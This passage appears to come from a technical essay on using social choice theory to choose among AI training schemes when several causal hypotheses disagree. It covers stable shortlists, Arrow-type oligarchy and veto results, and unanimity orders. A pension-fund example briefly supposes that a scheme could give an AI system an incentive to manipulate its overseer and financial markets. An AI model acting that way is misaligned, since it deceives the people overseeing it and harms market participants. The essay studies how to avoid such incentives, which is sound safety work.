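In the running example's cycle, any two of the three schemes form a stable shortlist. If the shortlist is R and M, only h₃ prefers Q to both, and its share of the vote is below the limit of one half for a list of two. Whichever pair the developer chooses, the hypothesis whose favorite is missing has its second choice on the list.

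In the five-hypothesis profile, the list R, M contains every hypothesis's top-ranked scheme. The list M, Q is unstable because three of the five hypotheses rank R above both. But the list R, Q counts as stable, even though every hypothesis ranks M above Q. A developer should therefore use the unanimity order to remove schemes like Q before making the shortlist.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose building a shortlist in rounds, each time adding models for users whom the earlier rounds served badly. They prove that, for a list of k models, with high probability the share of users who prefer any single outside model to the whole list is at most slightly over 16/k. This guarantee is empty for lists of 16 or fewer models, since 16/k is then at least 100%.

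The simulations gave better results than the guarantee. The simulated users were based on LMArena data for 20 AI models, with preferences clustered by prompt type. When users within each cluster mostly agreed, LMArena's method gave unstable lists of the top four and top five models. The two new ranking methods gave stable lists of every length at every level of disagreement tested. A developer with only a few schemes doesn't need these methods and can check every possible shortlist.

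### When one graph can veto a comparison

Reporting less than a full ranking doesn't fully avoid Arrow's problem. If only strict comparisons have to be transitive, R can tie with both M and Q even though M is above Q. But keeping Arrow's other conditions then creates an oligarchy, a group that prevails whenever its members agree. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014) shows that any disagreement among the members about a pair produces a tie.

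The proof resembles the proof of Arrow's theorem. Take the smallest decisive group of hypotheses, and suppose its members disagree about R and M. By independence, Q's position can't affect the result for R and M, so consider these ballots:

| Hypotheses | Ballot |
|---|---|
| Members that favor R | R, Q, M |
| Members that favor M | M, R, Q |
| Everyone else | Q first, R and M in any order |

All the members rank R above Q, so the overall ranking does too. If it also ranked M above R, it would have to rank M above Q. But only the members that favor M rank M above Q, so they would form a smaller decisive group, which is impossible. The members that favor R can therefore stop M from ranking above R, even if there is only one.

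*Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark, 1984) proves a similar result for rules that keep full transitivity but may leave pairs unranked. These rules also produce an oligarchy, but disagreement among its members leaves a pair unranked instead of tied. If the rule treats all voters alike, everyone belongs to the oligarchy. With a slightly stronger Pareto condition, the only possible rule is the unanimity order. Weymark describes a tradeoff between sharing power widely and comparing many pairs, since a dictator settles nearly every pair and an oligarchy of everyone settles only those on which nobody disagrees.

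Requiring even less consistency doesn't generally remove vetoes. Blair and Pollak (1982) studied rules whose strict comparisons need only avoid cycles. Under these rules, if there are more options than voters, some voter can veto a share of the pairwise comparisons, and that share approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

When there are fewer schemes than hypotheses, a developer can rule out cycles without giving any hypothesis a veto. Suppose there are five hypotheses, and one scheme ranks above another only if at least four hypotheses agree. No single hypothesis can then block a ranking that the other four support. Three schemes cannot form a cycle, because each ranking of one above another has the support of more than two-thirds of the hypotheses. With five schemes, a cycle becomes possible.

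Like Arrow's theorem, these theorems apply to standing policies that must handle any ballots, so a developer with a fixed list of hypotheses can choose whether to give each one a veto. Under the unanimity order, a hypothesis with a probability of 1% can block a comparison as easily as one with 60%. Adding a single graph with the ballot Q, M, R to the five-hypothesis profile would leave the order empty. Anyone could prevent a conclusion by adding one graph that others accepted as plausible, so a developer who allows vetoes needs strict standards for admitting graphs.

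Vetoes make the most sense when there is an acceptable default and a mistake would be hard to undo. If the pension fund can keep using human forecasters, it could refuse to adopt an AI scheme until every plausible hypothesis implies that the scheme is at least as safe as they are. If even one graph implied otherwise, the fund would have a reason to run an experiment before going ahead. But if the fund already uses R, the same rule would protect R. h₁ could block a switch to M even if h₂ is true and R is giving the system a reason to manipulate both the overseer and the markets.

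A developer could instead let each hypothesis veto any scheme that looks too dangerous under it, say one with two or more harmful incentives. In the running example, h₁ vetoes Q, h₂ vetoes R and h₃ vetoes M, so the developer would build none of them without more evidence. In the five-hypothesis profile, only M survives, because R and Q each have two harmful incentives under some hypothesis and M never has more than one. The Smith set for that profile contains only R, so a developer who cares most about avoiding the worst case could reject the scheme that the majority shortlist recommends.
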